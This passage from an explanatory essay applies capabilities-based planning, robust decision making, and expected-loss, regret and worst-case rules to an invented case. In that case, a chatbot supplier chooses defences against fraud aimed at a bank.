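Capabilities-based planning relies less on describing the attacker. In the 1990s, the United States planned its forces largely around fighting two regional wars at nearly the same time, typically against Iraq and North Korea. The Defense Department's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) proposed focusing more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy would be or where the war would happen. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), RAND analyst Paul Davis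 set out a method in which planners decide what they need to be able to do, test different ways of doing it in widely varying circumstances, and choose among them within a budget.

At the bank, useful capabilities might include freezing a suspicious payment within an hour and restoring lost records within a day. Planners would test them against threats such as fake staff messages, false loan applications and a dishonest clerk. The budget matters because nearly every capability would help against some attacker, so planners without a spending limit could justify buying all of them.

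Robust decision making uses computers to search for a plan's weaknesses. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) and applied it to economic growth and the environment. Analysts test a plan against a very large number of possible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. They look for common features among the futures in which it fails, change the plan, and test it again. They prefer plans that can adapt as events unfold. They consider probabilities later, to judge whether the conditions that would defeat the plan are likely enough to worry about.

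### Three defences, three rules

Suppose the company that supplies the bank's chatbot can afford one new defence next year. It could block requests more strictly, monitor accounts and respond faster, or pay for defences outside the model, such as payment delays and backups. It thinks the main threat has an 80% chance of being many novices, 15% of being a small expert team, and 5% of being something not on its list. The invented losses below are in millions of dollars and include the cost of the defence and the harm to honest users.

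| Defence | Many novices | Small expert team | Unlisted threat | Expected loss | Largest regret | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict blocking | 2 | 8 | 9 | **3.25** | 5 | 9 |
| Monitoring with fast response | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4.15 | **3** | 7 |
| Defences outside the model | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.75 | 4 | **6** |

Expected loss weights each loss by its probability. For strict blocking, this gives 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 9 = 3.25, the lowest of the three defences. Using this rule means assuming that the probabilities are roughly right and that a loss of 8 is exactly four times as bad as a loss of 2. The second assumption is false for a supplier that would go bankrupt at a loss of 8.

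A defence's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the defences would have had against the same threat. Blocking loses 9 against the unlisted threat, where outside defences lose 4, so its regret is 5. Monitoring's regret is never above 3, so a company that wants to avoid a decision that looks terrible in hindsight would choose it. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret in 1951, as a less pessimistic alternative to Abraham Wald's rule of minimising the largest loss.

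An odd weakness of the regret rule is that an option nobody would take can change how it ranks the others. Suppose the company is offered a fourth defence with losses of 10, 10 and 1. It would be the worst choice by all three rules. But it cuts the smallest possible loss against the unlisted threat from 4 to 1, which raises monitoring's largest regret to 6, while the largest regret for outside defences stays at 4. A company following the regret rule would now switch from monitoring to outside defences.

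Under Wald's rule, the company would choose outside defences because it would then lose no more than 6. The choice doesn't depend on how likely each loss is. The loss of 6 comes from novices, the most probable threat, so the company would probably lose three times as much as with strict blocking.

The company can also work out how wrong its probabilities would have to be to change the decision, as in robust decision making. If novices and experts keep their relative odds, blocking has the lowest expected loss until the probability of the unlisted threat reaches about 35%, seven times the estimate. But if the unlisted threat stays at 5%, the decision changes once the probability of an expert team reaches 30%, only twice the estimate. The company would therefore do better to spend its research time on the experts, even though it understands the unlisted threat less.

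Choosing without probabilities still requires guessing the losses in the unlisted column. The loss of 4 for outside defences reflects a belief that payment delays and backups will work against a threat nobody has seen. If that loss were 10, monitoring would be the best choice by both regret and worst loss.

### When the worst case decides everything

Worst-case rules can justify almost any restriction. Suppose the supplier could withdraw the chatbot, losing 5.5 in usefulness whatever the threat. The smallest worst-case loss among the other defences is 6, so under Wald's rule the supplier would withdraw the chatbot, even though strict blocking has a much lower expected loss. Minimising the largest regret gives some protection here, because withdrawal's largest regret is 3.5, compared with 3 for monitoring.

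If somebody adds a far-fetched catastrophe to the table in which every option except withdrawal loses 1,000, both rules will favour withdrawal, even if the catastrophe has only a one in a million chance of happening. An expected-loss calculation would add just 0.001 to the expected loss of each of the other options. Under either rule, whoever decides which threats belong in the table could therefore in effect make the decision.

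Planners can respond by considering the worst case for the restriction too. If the bank's own staff use the chatbot to spot fraud, and the gang can switch to an open-weight model, the worst-case loss from withdrawing it might be 9 instead of 5.5. Planners can also reserve worst-case rules for irrecoverable losses, or set the limits in advance, as nuclear regulators do. Requiring a credible route to harm would exclude far-fetched threats, but also some real ones that are unfamiliar.

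When an event has no precedent, a precise probability can make a guess look better supported than it is. *GovAI's Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic cyberattacks against the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is around 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so past attacks are little help in estimating its probability.

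Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on SaferAI's models, accept in *Risk Tiers* that some AI risks are too uncertain for numerical estimates to be useful. They recommend numerical estimates where possible, representative scenarios where not, and tests of a model's capabilities as a last resort. They think cybersecurity suits numerical estimates because there are records of past attacks and because AI will probably cause small harms there before large ones. The second reason is weaker if a single new model is suddenly much more capable than earlier ones.

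A company that wants the lowest expected loss and chooses strict blocking is acting as if the unlisted threat were less than about 35% likely, even if it never states a probability. A rough estimate may be enough for this decision, since strict blocking has the lowest expected loss whether the true figure is 2% or 12%.

The harder objection applies to both approaches, because robust decision making also depends on a list. A computer that simulates a million futures can vary only the things its programmers included. If none of them thought of a bank run started by a rumour, a plan could pass every simulation and still fail when one happens. An "unlisted" column is a reminder to allow for other threats, but it combines many different threats into one.

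### Mixing defences and revising the plan

Few companies have to choose a single defence. Suppose the supplier can split its budget, and half the money buys half the effect, so an even split between two defences gives the average of their losses. Splitting the budget evenly between monitoring and outside defences gives losses of 5, 4.5 and 5.5. The worst of these, 5.5, is lower than the worst loss from any single defence. An even split between blocking and outside defences gives losses of 4, 6.5 and 6.5. Its largest regret is 2.5, which is also lower than that of any single defence.

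However, the two mixtures have higher expected losses (4.95 and 4.5) than blocking alone (3.25). These figures average the losses of the single defences, so they can never be lower than the expected loss of the best one. Real mixtures may do better than these averages, because one defence can catch what another misses. They may also do worse, because half a backup system could be useless in an attack that wipes everything.

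The supplier can also decide in advance what would make it change the plan. In the example, blocking no longer has the lowest expected loss once the probability of an expert team exceeds 30%. A review at 20% would be sensible, because evidence about skilled attackers tends to arrive late and monitors miss many of them. A rising share of misuse types seen only once would be another reason for a review.

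SaferAI's researchers suggest checking a risk model's predictions against yearly damage figures. If the model predicts a tenfold rise and the figures show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. The Frontier Model Forum lists a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders as a reason to update threat models. Caputo and colleagues would also have developers reassess risk at fixed points, from before training until after release, so that reassessment doesn't depend on anybody noticing a change.

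Triggers work best for threats that grow slowly and for defences that a company can add quickly. The supplier could tighten its filters within days of a warning. But if the bank needs 18 months to build and test separate backups, it has to start before any sign of the attack that would require them.
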